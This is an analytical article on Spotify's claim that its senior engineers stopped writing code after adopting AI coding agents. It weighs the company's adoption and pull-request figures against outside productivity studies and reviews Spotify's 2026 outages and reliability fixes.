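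People outside engineering have started using the same tools. Some tried to build their ideas with Claude in Spotify's real apps, which are complicated, and had enough success that the company built a simpler route. Anyone at Spotify can now open Claude in the apps' repository, describe a feature and get a working version to install on a phone. Employees can try each other's prototypes through an internal app store.

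Gustavsson said in the interview that this takes an hour or two, and in the talk that it takes minutes. He said it used to take days, weeks or even months, when someone with an idea first had to persuade several engineers to build it. Senior executives "up to our co-CEOs" use the app store too. Their engineering teams could have built the same things but were busy with other work.

A prototype only has to show what an idea feels like. *AI Product Management at Spotify*, a November 2026 post by Spotify product managers Lindström, Vohra and Corona, warns that there can be a large gap between an exciting prototype and something that works reliably for hundreds of millions of users. Lindström, who wrote that part, lists response time, cost, data and integration with other systems among the questions that remain. So when a co-chief executive makes a prototype, engineers may have less to do at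 the start of a project, but they still have most of the work of turning the prototype into a product.

Non-engineers can also propose changes to the real product, because Spotify lets anyone prompt Honk through Slack. A product manager could, for example, ask Honk to correct a misleading label in the app. At least one product manager, Dimitri Mazmanov, also uses Claude Code himself. He wrote a September 2026 post on Spotify's engineering blog about reducing his use of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. Spotify has not said how many of its merged pull requests began with someone outside engineering.

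### What counts as writing a line of code?

In the strictest sense, an engineer who hasn't written a line since December has typed no code at all. If an agent misspells a variable name, the engineer asks the agent to correct it, even when typing the correction would be quicker. In a looser sense, the agent writes all the new code, but the engineer still edits it by hand. In the loosest sense, the engineer may have made changes too small to remember or to think of as writing code. Someone who changed a number in a settings file in January could honestly say in February that they had written nothing since December.

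Cherny described the difference between the first two senses in his conversation with Gustavsson. He said a model used to write perhaps 70 or 80 per cent of his code and he finished the rest in an IDE, but then he stopped having to edit code at all. Cherny works for Anthropic, so his account isn't evidence about Spotify. Gustavsson, who had said earlier that he no longer used an IDE, replied that the change had "completely inverted" how he worked. Neither statement rules out manual edits, since a programmer can open a text editor in a terminal.

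What an engineer counts as code also matters. Someone who writes a migration prompt with Java examples, or a test for the agent to satisfy, has typed some code, even if none of it ends up in the product. They could do this every day and still say truthfully that agents wrote every line of the finished software.

First-hand accounts by Spotify's engineers don't settle which sense Söderström's colleagues meant. Gustavsson's comes closest to confirming the claim, and he is one of the company's most senior engineers. Devon Edwards Joseph, a senior engineer, wrote the post about the dataset migration, which was under way that winter. He doesn't say whether anyone on the team still typed code, or who handled the Scio pipelines that Honk couldn't. His account is consistent with the claim but doesn't directly support it.

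At the March event in London, David Soria Parra of Anthropic recalled visiting an office where people were using IDEs and finding everyone using terminals three weeks later. Spotify's summary of the event doesn't identify whose office it was. No engineer in these accounts contradicts Söderström, but nearly all of them appeared on Spotify's blog or at events with its supplier, which would be unlikely to feature an engineer who still preferred to write code by hand.

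### How many engineers use AI, and for how much of the code?

Spotify has published several figures on its engineers' use of AI, but they measure different things. According to the abstract of Gustavsson's May talk (2026), 96 per cent of engineers "code with AI". In the talk itself, he said that more than 99 per cent use AI coding tools every week, a figure the company's blog repeated in June. In the interview, he said that 73 per cent of pull requests were "directly attributed to being AI-authored". The interview is undated, but he said in it that Honk v2 had been released that day, which suggests May.

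Tech Trenches' *Honk Is Not Magic* (2026) reports that Spotify executives gave shareholders a slightly different version at the company's Investor Day on 21 May, saying that 73 per cent of "code contributions" were AI-assisted.

| Figure | What it counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | Engineers who "code with AI" | 2026, probably before the May talk | Conference abstract, Gustavsson |
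| Over 99% | Engineers who use AI coding tools every week | May and June 2026 | Talk and blog post, Spotify |
| 73% | Pull requests that are "AI-authored" | Probably May 2026 | Interview, Anthropic |
| 73% | Code contributions that are AI-assisted | 21 May 2026 | Investor Day, reported by Tech Trenches |

The 96 per cent in the abstract of Gustavsson's conference talk was most likely just older than the 99 per cent given at the Investor Day. Tech Trenches points out that the figure rose within two days and suspects that the numbers grow with each new audience, but in the recorded talk Gustavsson was already telling developers "more than 99%". He also said that he had repeatedly updated another figure on his slides in the two weeks before. The 96 per cent may also have measured something else, because "code with AI" has no time limit, whereas the 99 per cent refers to "every week".

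Tech Trenches is right, though, that Spotify hasn't defined what counts as using a tool. The company's engineers have had several to choose from, including Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, according to the AI Engineering Podcast. Some of these can finish a line the programmer has started typing. Someone who accepts one such suggestion and writes everything else by hand may count towards the 99 per cent just as Gustavsson does with his ten sessions. The figure shows that almost nobody at Spotify avoids AI altogether, but it doesn't measure how many have stopped writing code.

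The 73 per cent figure is more informative because it covers finished work, but "AI-authored" is a misleading name for it. In the talk, Gustavsson said an agent authored most pull requests "together with the developer". In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely quotes a summary of the interview that uses "AI-assisted" instead. That term is safer because Spotify hasn't said how much of a pull request an AI must write for it to count.

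Spotify also has not said which pull requests it includes in the total. Fleet Management's scripts used to make about half of Spotify's pull requests. Suppose that scripts and people each made 50, and that people then made 76 per cent more, the rise in pull request frequency that Spotify reports. People would now make 88, and the scripts' 50 would be 36 per cent of the total. But if AI has a part in 73 per cent of pull requests, only 27 per cent are made without it. So Spotify has probably excluded most of the script-made changes, or the scripts' share has fallen a lot since 2025.

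Even an exact figure for the share of pull requests that used AI would not give the share of code that AI wrote, because pull requests vary in size. Suppose a team merges 100 pull requests and uses AI for small jobs in 73 of them. Each of those 73 has 20 lines, and AI wrote half of them, for a total of 730 lines. The other 27 have 100 lines each, all typed by people. AI has then written 730 of 4,160 lines, or about 18 per cent.

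In a second team with the sizes reversed, the 73 AI-assisted pull requests have 100 lines each, all written by AI, and the other 27 have 20 lines each. AI has written 7,300 of this team's 7,840 lines, or about 93 per cent. Both teams would report that 73 per cent of their pull requests were AI-assisted. Spotify's share of AI-written lines could lie anywhere in this range or outside it.

If "AI-assisted" covers any help at all, the remaining 27 per cent of the pull requests Spotify counted in the spring of 2026 involved no recorded help from AI. Some of these may have come from scripts, or from engineers who copied code out of a chat window that Spotify doesn't track. But it is hard to believe that none of them contained code a person had typed, so headlines saying that all of Spotify's engineers had given up coding were almost certainly wrong. The figure doesn't show whether the most senior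 engineers were among those still typing code.

### Which records would test the claim?

Spotify could check Söderström's statement fairly easily. Gustavsson said in May that the company instruments all its pull requests and tracks many measurements from them. Spotify would have to define "most senior engineers", for example as everyone above a certain job grade, before looking at what they did, so that it couldn't just pick the people who fit the statement.

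Git's history would show which changes those engineers saved between the start of December and 10 February, but not whether a person or an agent typed them. To find that out, Spotify would need the logs of their Claude Code sessions, if it kept them, which record the agent's edits. It could then compare the agent's last version of each file with the version the engineer merged. Any line that appears only in the merged version came from somewhere else, perhaps the engineer, another AI tool or an automatic formatter. Spotify could take a sample of these lines and ask the engineers who submitted them where they came from. The answers would show how many manual corrections people leave out when they say they have written no code.

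The records should go back at least a year, because some very senior engineers write little code anyway. One who merged two small changes in the autumn and none in the winter would fit Söderström's description without having changed how they work. It would be much better evidence if an engineer had merged 40 changes before December and 60 after, all 60 of them through agents.

Spotify also regularly surveys all its engineers about their work. If it asked whether they had edited any code by hand in the past four weeks, it could tell roughly how many at each level of seniority had stopped. The company has published the share who say AI makes them more productive, but not the share who still edit code by hand.

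## Do Spotify's engineers get more done?

Spotify's main evidence that AI has made its engineers more productive is a rise in pull requests. Gustavsson put the increase at 60 per cent in the abstract for his May 2026 talk and at 76 per cent in the talk itself. Both figures probably come from the same count at different dates, because he said the number kept growing while he was preparing his slides. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the number of changes Spotify merged each month had more than doubled by the autumn.

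Spotify hasn't said which month it measures either percentage from, whether it counts pull requests when engineers open or merge them, or whether it adjusts for the number of engineers. The graph Gustavsson showed had been climbing slowly for a long time before it jumped around the release of Opus 4.5, so some of the 76 per cent increase might have happened anyway. But the timing of the jump is good evidence that AI caused at least part of the increase.

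Spotify also makes around 4,500 deployments a day, about one and a half per engineer. Gustavsson used the number to show how easily his colleagues can release a change, but gave no earlier number for comparison. Many of these deployments are probably routine updates from Fleet Management, which was shipping them long before Honk existed. The figure therefore doesn't show that AI has sped anything up.

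Spotify gives before-and-after times for prototypes, as it does for migrations. It says prototypes that used to take days or weeks now take minutes. The older figure seems to include the time an employee spent persuading engineers to build the idea, so the speedup in building alone is probably smaller.

### Are more pull requests more work?

A pull request can correct a spelling mistake or rebuild the search page, and either adds one to the total. Engineers can raise the total without doing more work by splitting a job into several pull requests, and Spotify's advice to ask an agent for one change at a time probably encourages this. Fixing a bug that an agent introduced also adds a pull request.

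Suppose a team used to merge 100 pull requests a month and now merges 176, but the average one is worth 30 per cent less. The team's output is then worth about 123 of the old pull requests (176 × 0.7), a rise of 23 per cent. If the average value fell by 43 per cent, there would be no gain.

Spotify hasn't published anything that shows how the value of its pull requests has changed, and they may have become more valuable. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) quote a colleague at Microsoft who used an agent for large changes they would never have attempted before, such as splitting a huge test project into five files. If Spotify's engineers do the same, 76 per cent could be too low.

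Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer who co-founded the software company HashiCorp, raised a more basic objection, that nobody can tell from such counts whether users are getting a better product. He is right about the figures Spotify has published, because an app that changes constantly can easily become worse. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found moderately more new apps across four major app marketplaces but no increase in total usage. But people have limited time for apps, so total usage could stay flat even if the apps got better.

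The best reply to Hashimoto is that a company like Spotify can't know in advance which features people will like, so it has to try them. Gustavsson said Spotify has always had far more ideas than it could build. If one idea in ten works, a company that tries 30 a year instead of 20 gets three good features instead of two. This assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the earlier ones, and they may well not be, since companies tend to build the most promising ones first. Spotify could check, because it runs A/B tests, in which some users get a new version while others keep the old one. Publishing how many changes passed these tests before and after its engineers started using agents would answer Hashimoto much better than a count of pull requests.

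Söderström said Spotify launched more than 50 features in 2025, according to Complete Music Update's transcript. That count is closer to what users notice, but Spotify had almost certainly built most of those features before the change he dated to December, so the count can't measure the change's effect. He also gave no figure for 2024, so investors couldn't tell whether 50 was unusual.

The three features Söderström named, Prompted Playlist, Page Match and About the Song, had all launched "in the last few weeks". He was speaking on 10 February, so at least some of them probably came out in 2026. Engineers may have used the new agents on them, but he didn't say so. A useful comparison would need the number of features launched in 2026, counted using the same definition of a feature.

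### Can engineers judge their own speed?

In its June 2026 post, Spotify reported that 94 per cent of its engineers say AI has made them more productive. The figure comes from a regular survey of all engineers, whose results arrived the week before Gustavsson's talk. He added that engineers' ratings of their own productivity were at a record high, but he didn't give the ratings. Spotify hasn't said how many engineers answered. It also hasn't said how much more productive they felt, so the 94 per cent could include both engineers who save ten minutes a week and engineers who work twice as fast.

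Developers have badly misjudged how AI affects their speed before. Between February and June 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers of open-source software (METR, 2026). The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. But the developers overestimated the benefit by 40 percentage points on average, so they typically thought AI had made them about a fifth faster.

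The trial ended five months before Opus 4.5 was released, and its participants used tools such as Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how fast Spotify's engineers work with Claude Code in 2026, but the result is still a good reason not to treat the 94 per cent as a measurement of speed.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers needed 18 per cent less time with AI and the newcomers 4 per cent less. Both results are uncertain enough to be compatible with a slowdown of up to 9 per cent. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the experiment often missed the people and tasks that gained most from AI. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between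 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand.

METR also had trouble timing people who ran several agents at once and did something else while they waited, which is how Gustavsson works every day. Spotify would now find it hard to run its own trial, since more than 99 per cent of its engineers use AI tools every week and many would presumably refuse to stop.

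People can also work faster without producing much more that matters. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, 87 of them software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much more value they created ranged only from 1.4 to 2 times. METR thinks this is probably because AI makes some unimportant jobs so quick that people start doing them. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard that isn't very useful and would have taken far too long by hand.

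METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. The survey is a rough guide at best, because METR found many respondents through its contacts and only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied. But half the respondents regularly used Claude Code, so the survey is much closer to the situation of Spotify's engineers than the 2025 trial was.

Of the available studies, METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers the period closest to the one Söderström described. It uses 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. An LLM estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and the author compared that with the time actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from roughly 1.5x to 13x across the seven people.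 The author treats these figures as a soft upper limit and thinks the real productivity gain was much smaller. Even a fraction of the estimated savings would be noticeable, though, so it isn't surprising that some of Spotify's engineers felt their work had changed sharply that winter.

### What happened when companies adopted agents

The Microsoft study is the closest match to Spotify. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied professional engineers at a large software company who used Claude Code or Copilot CLI, a similar agent from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, in early 2026. They estimated how many pull requests engineers using either tool in the week of 5 January would have merged without it, based on colleagues who never used either. The adopters merged 24 per cent more than the estimate (uncertainty range about 15 to 34 per cent) through the end of April, and the gain did not clearly fade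 during that time.

Engineers who adopt a new tool early may differ from those who don't, so the authors also compared each engineer's output from week to week. Engineers merged 50 per cent more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use them. The authors caution that the weeks of heavy use may have contained easier work. Among engineers who used only one of the tools, Claude Code users merged 11 per cent more pull requests in weeks when they used it, and Copilot CLI users merged 25 per cent more. The authors work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot CLI.

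Even the heaviest weeks at Microsoft fall well short of Spotify's 76 per cent. Spotify's figure could still be right, because the two companies may be measuring different things. Microsoft's engineers already had AI help in their code editors, so the study measures only what the agents added. Spotify's figure has an unknown starting date and may cover every AI tool introduced since then. Spotify's unusually uniform code may also suit agents better. But Murphy-Hill and colleagues subtracted the growth that would have happened anyway, and Spotify has not said that it did. Microsoft's 24 per cent is probably a better first guess than 76 per cent at how much agents alone increased Spotify's pull requests.

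*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) has the broadest evidence on whether companies also finish more products. It uses records from 718 firms, covering 300 million events such as code changes, project tasks and meetings. Because the firms adopted AI at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare firms that had adopted it with firms that hadn't yet. Firms that adopted coding agents produced 23 per cent more pull requests and 30 per cent more lines of code.

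Chen and Stratton then counted completed tasks and completed projects in Jira, a program many software teams use to track their work. Both counts rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. They also checked whether the average task had become larger, which would have hidden some of the gain, and found no sign that it had.

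Their data end in March 2026, only four months after Opus 4.5 was released, and some engineers at these firms may have barely used the agents. Spotify, where almost everyone uses AI, could well have done better. But it could just as easily have the same gap between the code its engineers write and the work they finish, and a count of pull requests wouldn't show it.

Better models may not close that gap by themselves. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had just started using it and had to go back to weaker models. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, but that difference could be chance. They did not open fewer pull requests during the ban. Hua also found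 that developers who switched to newer Claude models during 2026 merged 2.4 per cent more pull requests a week compared with those who didn't switch, which could also be chance.

The developers Hua studied worked on public projects, often their own, and in a sample of their pull requests they had merged 95 per cent themselves. They were already merging more than nine in ten pull requests within a week, which left little room for improvement. At Spotify, the team that owns the code normally reviews a change first, so a better model might help more by giving reviewers less to correct. Hua also looked only at model changes from February 2026 onwards, after Opus 4.5 came out. The study therefore can't show whether Söderström was right about December, but it gives reason to doubt that Spotify's output will jump with each new model.

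### From writing code to choosing what to build

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, three of them for coding and seven for planning, design, review and testing. Even if coding became instant, the project would still take seven weeks, so it would run at most about 1.43 times as fast. For a project to run 1.76 times as fast, coding would have to take up at least 43 per cent of the original time. Spotify hasn't published the real share.

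The limit applies to a single project. An engineer with eight agents can move several projects forward at once, so a company may finish more of them in a year even if each one still takes months. But people have to plan and review all of them. Demirer and colleagues estimated how easily AI can replace human effort in software production, and found an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A value that low means more AI helps little without more human work. In the standard economic formula, if AI and people start out equally important, doubling the AI's contribution while people's stays the same raises output by only about 21 per cent.

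Code review came under pressure first at Spotify. Gustavsson pointed out that 76 per cent more pull requests means 76 per cent more to review. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day on reviews would now need an hour and three-quarters, unless Spotify approves more changes automatically or the engineer reads them less carefully. Chen and Stratton found the same bottleneck in the firms they studied after those firms adopted agents. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions more often.

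Reviewers may also get less help from whoever submitted the change. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues asked 54 computer science students to build a simple web game, randomly giving each either an agent that edited the code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code. The students had at most 50 minutes and used an older model, GPT-4.1, so the results are a weak guide to how senior engineers would do in a codebase they know well. However, students who pasted in their prompts or accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand their code less, and busy professionals can easily do both.

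Gustavsson said Spotify's projects used to spend most of their time waiting for developers, so the company didn't have to make many decisions about what to build. Now that developers build faster, projects increasingly wait for someone to decide which ideas to explore and what to release. He said coding was still a bottleneck, but a smaller one, and he expected Spotify to build products very differently in about six months.

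His colleague Tyson Singer, Spotify's head of technology and platforms, had made a similar argument in January on The Engineering Leadership Podcast. He called the industry's obsession with the "Build It" phase of development shortsighted and said Spotify was also using AI for the strategy and prototypes that come before it and the maintenance that comes after.

Quick prototypes help with some of these decisions because managers can try an idea before committing engineers to it, but they also leave managers with more ideas to choose between. Söderström told investors in February that the senior managers who run Spotify meet for three hours every week to make decisions and remove obstacles. If agents double the number of promising prototypes, these managers will have half as long to discuss each one or will have to leave more choices to individual teams.

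## Has the faster pace harmed Spotify's reliability?

Every change to a running service can break something, so a company that merges twice as many changes should expect about twice as many failures unless it makes each change safer. Spotify's monthly merged changes had more than doubled by autumn 2026, and InfoQ reported that the company had reviewed its quality and reliability controls as a result.

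In his article of 16 September, Singer named four areas that had come under pressure at once: the processing of uploaded audio and video, automated changes to Spotify's components, the quality of the mobile app, and computing capacity, which was in short supply. He blamed the pace of change, both inside Spotify and outside it, and wrote that "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work, was not one of the problems.

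At Spotify's size, something is always failing. According to Singer, 777 million people use the service each month on more than 2,000 kinds of device. About 100 million devices or apps are connected at any moment, and Spotify's nearly 3,000 services handle 11–12 million requests a second. If one request in a million failed, there would still be about a million failures a day. Outages in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that the faster pace harmed reliability, unless they were more frequent or more serious than before.

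### Was 2026 a bad year?

On 12 May, many listeners could not log in from around noon until shortly before 5 p.m. New York time, and Spotify did not explain the problem (Engadget, 2026, *Spotify has recovered from an outage that lasted hours*). Spotify's own notice, copied by the monitoring site Pingoru in *Spotify incident* (2026), gives a duration of just over six hours. Spotify had another outage on 16 June and fixed it the same morning (Miller, 2026, *PSA*). Tom's Guide (2026) covered another live on 14 July, and two separate faults followed on 27 July (Conditt, 2026, *Spotify experienced another major outage*).

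Spotify and Anthropic's Claude both failed on the morning of 29 September, as Reuters' *Spotify and Claude recover after brief outage in US* (2026) reported. The Jerusalem Post's *Spotify down for international users, Downdetector shows* gave more than 17,000 US user reports for Spotify and more than 11,000 for Claude. The timing doesn't show that Spotify needs Claude to play music. If Claude goes down, engineers lose their agents, but software already running should keep running. A shared supplier might have caused both outages, or the outages might have been unrelated.

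The trouble continued after Singer's article. On 24 November, Spotify logged people out and told some that their username or password was wrong. *Spotify outage locks thousands of users out of accounts* (Siddiqui, 2026) cited over 16,000 reports on Downdetector, a site that counts users' complaints. The service recovered later that day, according to *Spotify back online after outage triggers more than 14,000 user reports* (Ramesh, 2026).

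Spotify also had long outages before it had coding agents. Spotify's *Incident Report* (2023) describes an outage in January 2023 in which playback and most other functions failed. Scheduled maintenance on Spotify's code storage had disrupted the system its computers use to find each other. Engineers needed three and a half hours to restore the service, partly because they couldn't reach their own internal tools. Spotify's *Incident Report* (2025) describes an outage of almost the same length that affected users worldwide on 16 April 2025.

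Spotify may well have been less reliable in 2026 than in earlier years, which is the impression the press coverage gives. Spotify's incident reports cover only the failures it chose to write up, so they can't be used to count the smaller ones in earlier years. Outage.Report's *Is Spotify down?* lists 20 incidents in the 12 months to 25 September 2026, with an average length of 57 minutes, for a total of 19 hours, or about 0.2 per cent of the year. The site relies on user reports and includes some very small incidents, such as one in August with 37 reports. It gives no count for the previous year, so its figures can't be used to tell whether outages became more frequent.

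### The podcasts that didn't appear

Gergely Orosz, a Spotify customer who writes *The Pulse*, has published a rough before-and-after comparison. He used to upload video episodes of his podcast to Spotify on Wednesdays. In July 2026 he wrote that nothing major had gone wrong for eighteen months, but then Spotify failed on 20 May, 17 June and 24 June. He counts this as three weeks out of five, though the dates span six Wednesdays. The 17 June failure was a general outage rather than a podcast problem. Miller reported a general outage on 16 June, so either Orosz has the date slightly wrong or the trouble came back.

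Orosz had three failures in six weeks after eighteen good months. That would be unlikely to happen by chance to any particular podcast, but Spotify hosts a great many, and the people with the worst luck are the most likely to write about it.

Spotify explained the 20 May incident to him by email. It had introduced a new signal for deciding whether an episode was ready to publish, but had not connected it properly to the step that starts publication. As a result, a small number of episodes finished processing but publication did not start. Spotify called this "a real bug, not a wide outage". It is the clearest known case that year of a change breaking something through a simple programming mistake.

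A human programmer can easily forget to connect two parts of a system, and so can an agent that sees only one of them. Spotify didn't tell Orosz who or what wrote the change. AI probably had some part in it, since 73 per cent of the pull requests Spotify counted that spring were AI-assisted, but AI probably also had a part in most of the changes that worked.

The failure on 24 June was larger and had more causes. Before a video episode appears, Spotify has to transcode it, which means converting it into the formats its apps need. That day the transcoding system ran out of capacity, and episodes that normally appear within minutes took hours. Spotify's *Content Ingestion & Podcast Video Incident Report*, published on 20 July, lists four contributing factors:

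- The system had too little spare capacity for a sudden delivery of many episodes.
- A routine batch job was reprocessing old episodes at the same time.
- Spotify had recently improved its video quality at low data rates, which made each episode take more processing.
- After a move to more powerful hardware, a bug in the software that assigns work to machines reduced output by about 10 per cent.

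Two of these came from recent changes to the system, and neither would have caused much trouble alone. The improved video worked as intended. A test on one episode could have confirmed that it looked better and played properly, but not that the system could handle hundreds of creators uploading at once. Spotify has since added about 67 per cent more transcoding capacity. Fixing the bug would have raised the system's output at the time by only about a ninth, so the shortage of capacity was probably the more serious problem.

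Slow detection made the delay worse. Early alerts appeared at 13:30 UTC, but engineers didn't recognise a wider capacity problem. They stopped the batch job at 16:35 and began a formal incident response at 17:34, three minutes after the first complaint from a creator. They fixed the scheduling bug at 20:49, brought extra machines online shortly after midnight and cleared the queues at 01:02. In the meantime, some creators had uploaded their missing episodes again, which added to the queue. Spotify accepted the blame, because its system should have told creators that the first upload had arrived.

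Orosz noticed that the first published timeline was wrong. He had emailed Spotify at about 17:30, before the automated alerts that triggered the response, and the company corrected the timeline after he complained. The correction was small, but outsiders rely on Spotify's own accounts for nearly everything they know about these failures.

Singer described two older weaknesses in the same system. If Spotify couldn't process a media file, the failure might not alert the engineer on duty, and nobody would notice for hours. Valid videos could also wait in a full queue without setting off an alarm. Spotify now monitors the whole path from upload to publication, so it can notice a missing episode even when each step appears to be working. It also runs batch jobs at lower priority, so new episodes go first when machines are scarce, and it pushes uploads from "bad actors" down the queue. Spotify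 processes more than 500,000 new songs, videos, podcasts and audiobooks a day, so even a modest share of unwanted uploads takes up a lot of computing time.

Orosz has a different explanation. He thinks Spotify's leaders are so taken with AI that they have neglected reliability, and he calls this a corporate form of "AI psychosis". If he is right, the code itself could be good, and the harm would come from managers and engineers spending their time on agents instead of building an upload-status page or better alarms. Singer had told him in March that the company put reliability far ahead of AI adoption. Orosz knew that some executives had argued for reliability and assumed they had lost the argument.

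His best evidence is that the communication problems persisted. After 20 May, Spotify promised him it would review how it told creators about delays, but five weeks later many creators learned from their audiences that their episodes were missing. His other evidence is weaker. He quotes a summary of Gustavsson's interview with Anthropic and complains that Spotify only talks about AI, but an interview with an AI supplier is bound to be about AI. The interview doesn't show how many engineers Spotify assigned to podcast reliability, or whether it moved any to other work.

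### Updates that reach everything

A faulty library breaks one component when a single team installs it, but Fleet Management can install it across the company in a day. The automated upgrade that Singer says passed Spotify's checks and then failed in production is an example of this danger, and it affected listeners. According to ZenML, automated tests became essential once Spotify let software merge changes without human review.

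That upgrade may not have involved AI, since ordinary scripts handled such updates long before Honk. Singer did not say which library was upgraded, how many components broke or how long the failure lasted.

Spotify responded by strengthening its safeguards and expanding its capacity for rollbacks, which replace a faulty version of the software with the previous one. Rolling back one component is simple, but undoing an upgrade across hundreds of them means releasing all the old versions again. A rollback can also fail if the new version has already changed stored data in a way the old one can't read.

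Spotify also limits damage with progressive rollouts, which it describes in *What is a Progressive Rollout?* The company gives a new version to perhaps 1 per cent of users, watches for crashes and other problems, and increases the share only if everything looks fine. This works well for faults that appear within hours, as most do. It would not have helped much on 24 June, when the trouble came from the total amount of work.

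The third part of the response is to schedule automated changes during the owning team's working hours, so that someone who understands the component is available if it breaks. This is odd, because Spotify's automatic merging service followed that rule years earlier. Perhaps some kinds of update bypassed the service, or perhaps Spotify merged changes during the day and released them at night. Either way, the safeguard was less complete than Spotify's earlier description suggested.

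### When there are no spare computers

Spotify runs its service in several regions, each with its own computers. If one region fails, Spotify sends that region's traffic to another. This is called a failover, and it requires spare capacity. If three equal regions each run at 60 per cent of capacity and one fails, the other two have to run at 90 per cent, which they can do. If they had each been running at 75 per cent, the remaining two would need 112.5 per cent, and some requests would fail or become very slow.

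Singer wrote that Spotify used to get extra computing power more or less whenever it needed it. Now AI companies and their customers are using so much that ordinary processors and graphics chips are scarce across the industry. When Spotify ran failovers earlier in 2026, problems that had been too small to notice became visible to users. He called this a real but indirect effect of AI on Spotify's service.

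This explanation has nothing to do with how Spotify's engineers write code, although Spotify, too, is using more computing power for AI. Honk's sessions run on servers, and every additional pull request needs builds and tests. Spotify hasn't said whether this work runs on the same machines that handle listeners' traffic or how much capacity it takes, and the amount could be too small to matter.

After an incident in May, Spotify doubled the capacity it reserves at the edge of its network, where users' requests first arrive. Singer didn't give the date, but the incident may well have been the 12 May outage. Spotify has also accepted that less important services may have to do without reserved capacity during a failover. It can already manually redirect part of the traffic between its own services. In September it was still working on doing the same for user traffic and on testing whether other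 regions could absorb the overflow.

### More changes in each release

Singer came closest to saying that faster coding had hurt quality when he discussed the mobile app. He wrote that Spotify had gone through the same cycle for over a decade, in which teams rush to release new features, the app gets worse, and the company then shifts people and incentives towards repairing it. AI speeds up this cycle. In his view, AI-assisted code isn't inherently worse, but Spotify's methods for measuring and maintaining quality have to keep up with how fast it can now build.

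Spotify says that each week it makes a separate copy of the app's code for the next release and then accepts only critical bug fixes in that copy. Members of the public try a beta version, and on a Friday the teams test their own parts of the app by hand. If engineers merge twice as many app changes and releases stay weekly, the teams have twice as many changes to test that Friday. When something breaks, engineers have twice as many possible causes to look through.

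Releases may also have become larger across the company, which would make failures harder to trace. Splunk's *Beyond the Music*, a supplier's undated account that uses figures from 2024, reports more than 4,100 deployments a day at Spotify. By May 2026 there were about 4,500 a day, an increase of about 10 per cent, while pull requests had increased far more. But some pull requests change only tests or documentation and never reach users, and Spotify may have counted deployments differently in the two years.

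Singer wrote that individual releases can look healthy while small regressions, meaning things that used to work better, build up over time or affect only particular phones. Spotify's remedy is to broaden its guardrail metrics, which are measurements such as crashes or loading time that a change must not make worse. Spotify's *42 percent rolled back* gives the example of a 0.2 per cent decline in a metric that nobody was watching. Fifty such declines in a row would leave that metric almost 10 per cent worse (0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.905), and teams that merge more changes would reach that point sooner.

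The title refers to the share of experiments that Spotify reverses after testing them on users. Spotify's *When AI writes the code, who decides what ships?* gives the same 42 per cent for experiments on Confidence, its testing platform, and argues that teams can now build more than they can properly test. Both articles promote Confidence, so Spotify has a reason to make the risk sound large. The percentage is not a defect rate, because a feature can work as its engineers intended and still make people listen less, but it does show that good intentions and passing tests are a poor guide to whether a change improves the product. A rise in the share since December 2025 would suggest that the extra changes were worse on average, but Spotify has given only one figure.

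### Is AI-written code more likely to fail?

The Pragmatic Engineer, Orosz's newsletter, reports that Amazon's retail division had a sharp rise in outages caused by its own AI agents. Amazon now requires a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues. The newsletter also reports that Anthropic overlooked an irritating fault on its main Claude website while Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's production code. These cases make it harder to accept Singer's assurance without figures, though they don't show what happened at Spotify.

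Spotify's choice of fixes is some evidence for Singer's view. If its own reviews had found that agents were writing faulty code, Spotify would probably have tightened human review, as Amazon did. Instead, it has mostly added capacity, alarms and ways to undo changes, while looking for more pull requests that it can safely approve without a person. But a company determined to keep its agents working at full speed might make the same choices. Singer is also helping to sell Spotify's internal technology to other companies. Three weeks after his article on quality, Spotify published his introduction to a range of these products, under the slogan "Proven at Spotify, now yours."

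Outside research supports part of his argument. In *AI is an Amplifier*, Harvey (2026) presents the 2025 findings of DORA, a Google research programme on how companies build and release software. He argues that AI amplifies what an organisation already does well or badly, and that companies have to address bottlenecks such as code review to reduce unstable releases. Spotify's silent processing failures fit this description, since they existed before the recent rush and did more damage once the system was under strain. But the amplifier idea is hard to test on a single company, because if Spotify's service had become more reliable, one could just as easily say that AI had amplified its good habits.

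Chen and Stratton found that reviewers request more revisions after firms adopt agents, but this finding is also ambiguous. The agents may write worse code, or reviewers may be more suspicious of it. Either way, reviewers catch those problems before the code is merged, so the finding is weak evidence about what reaches users.

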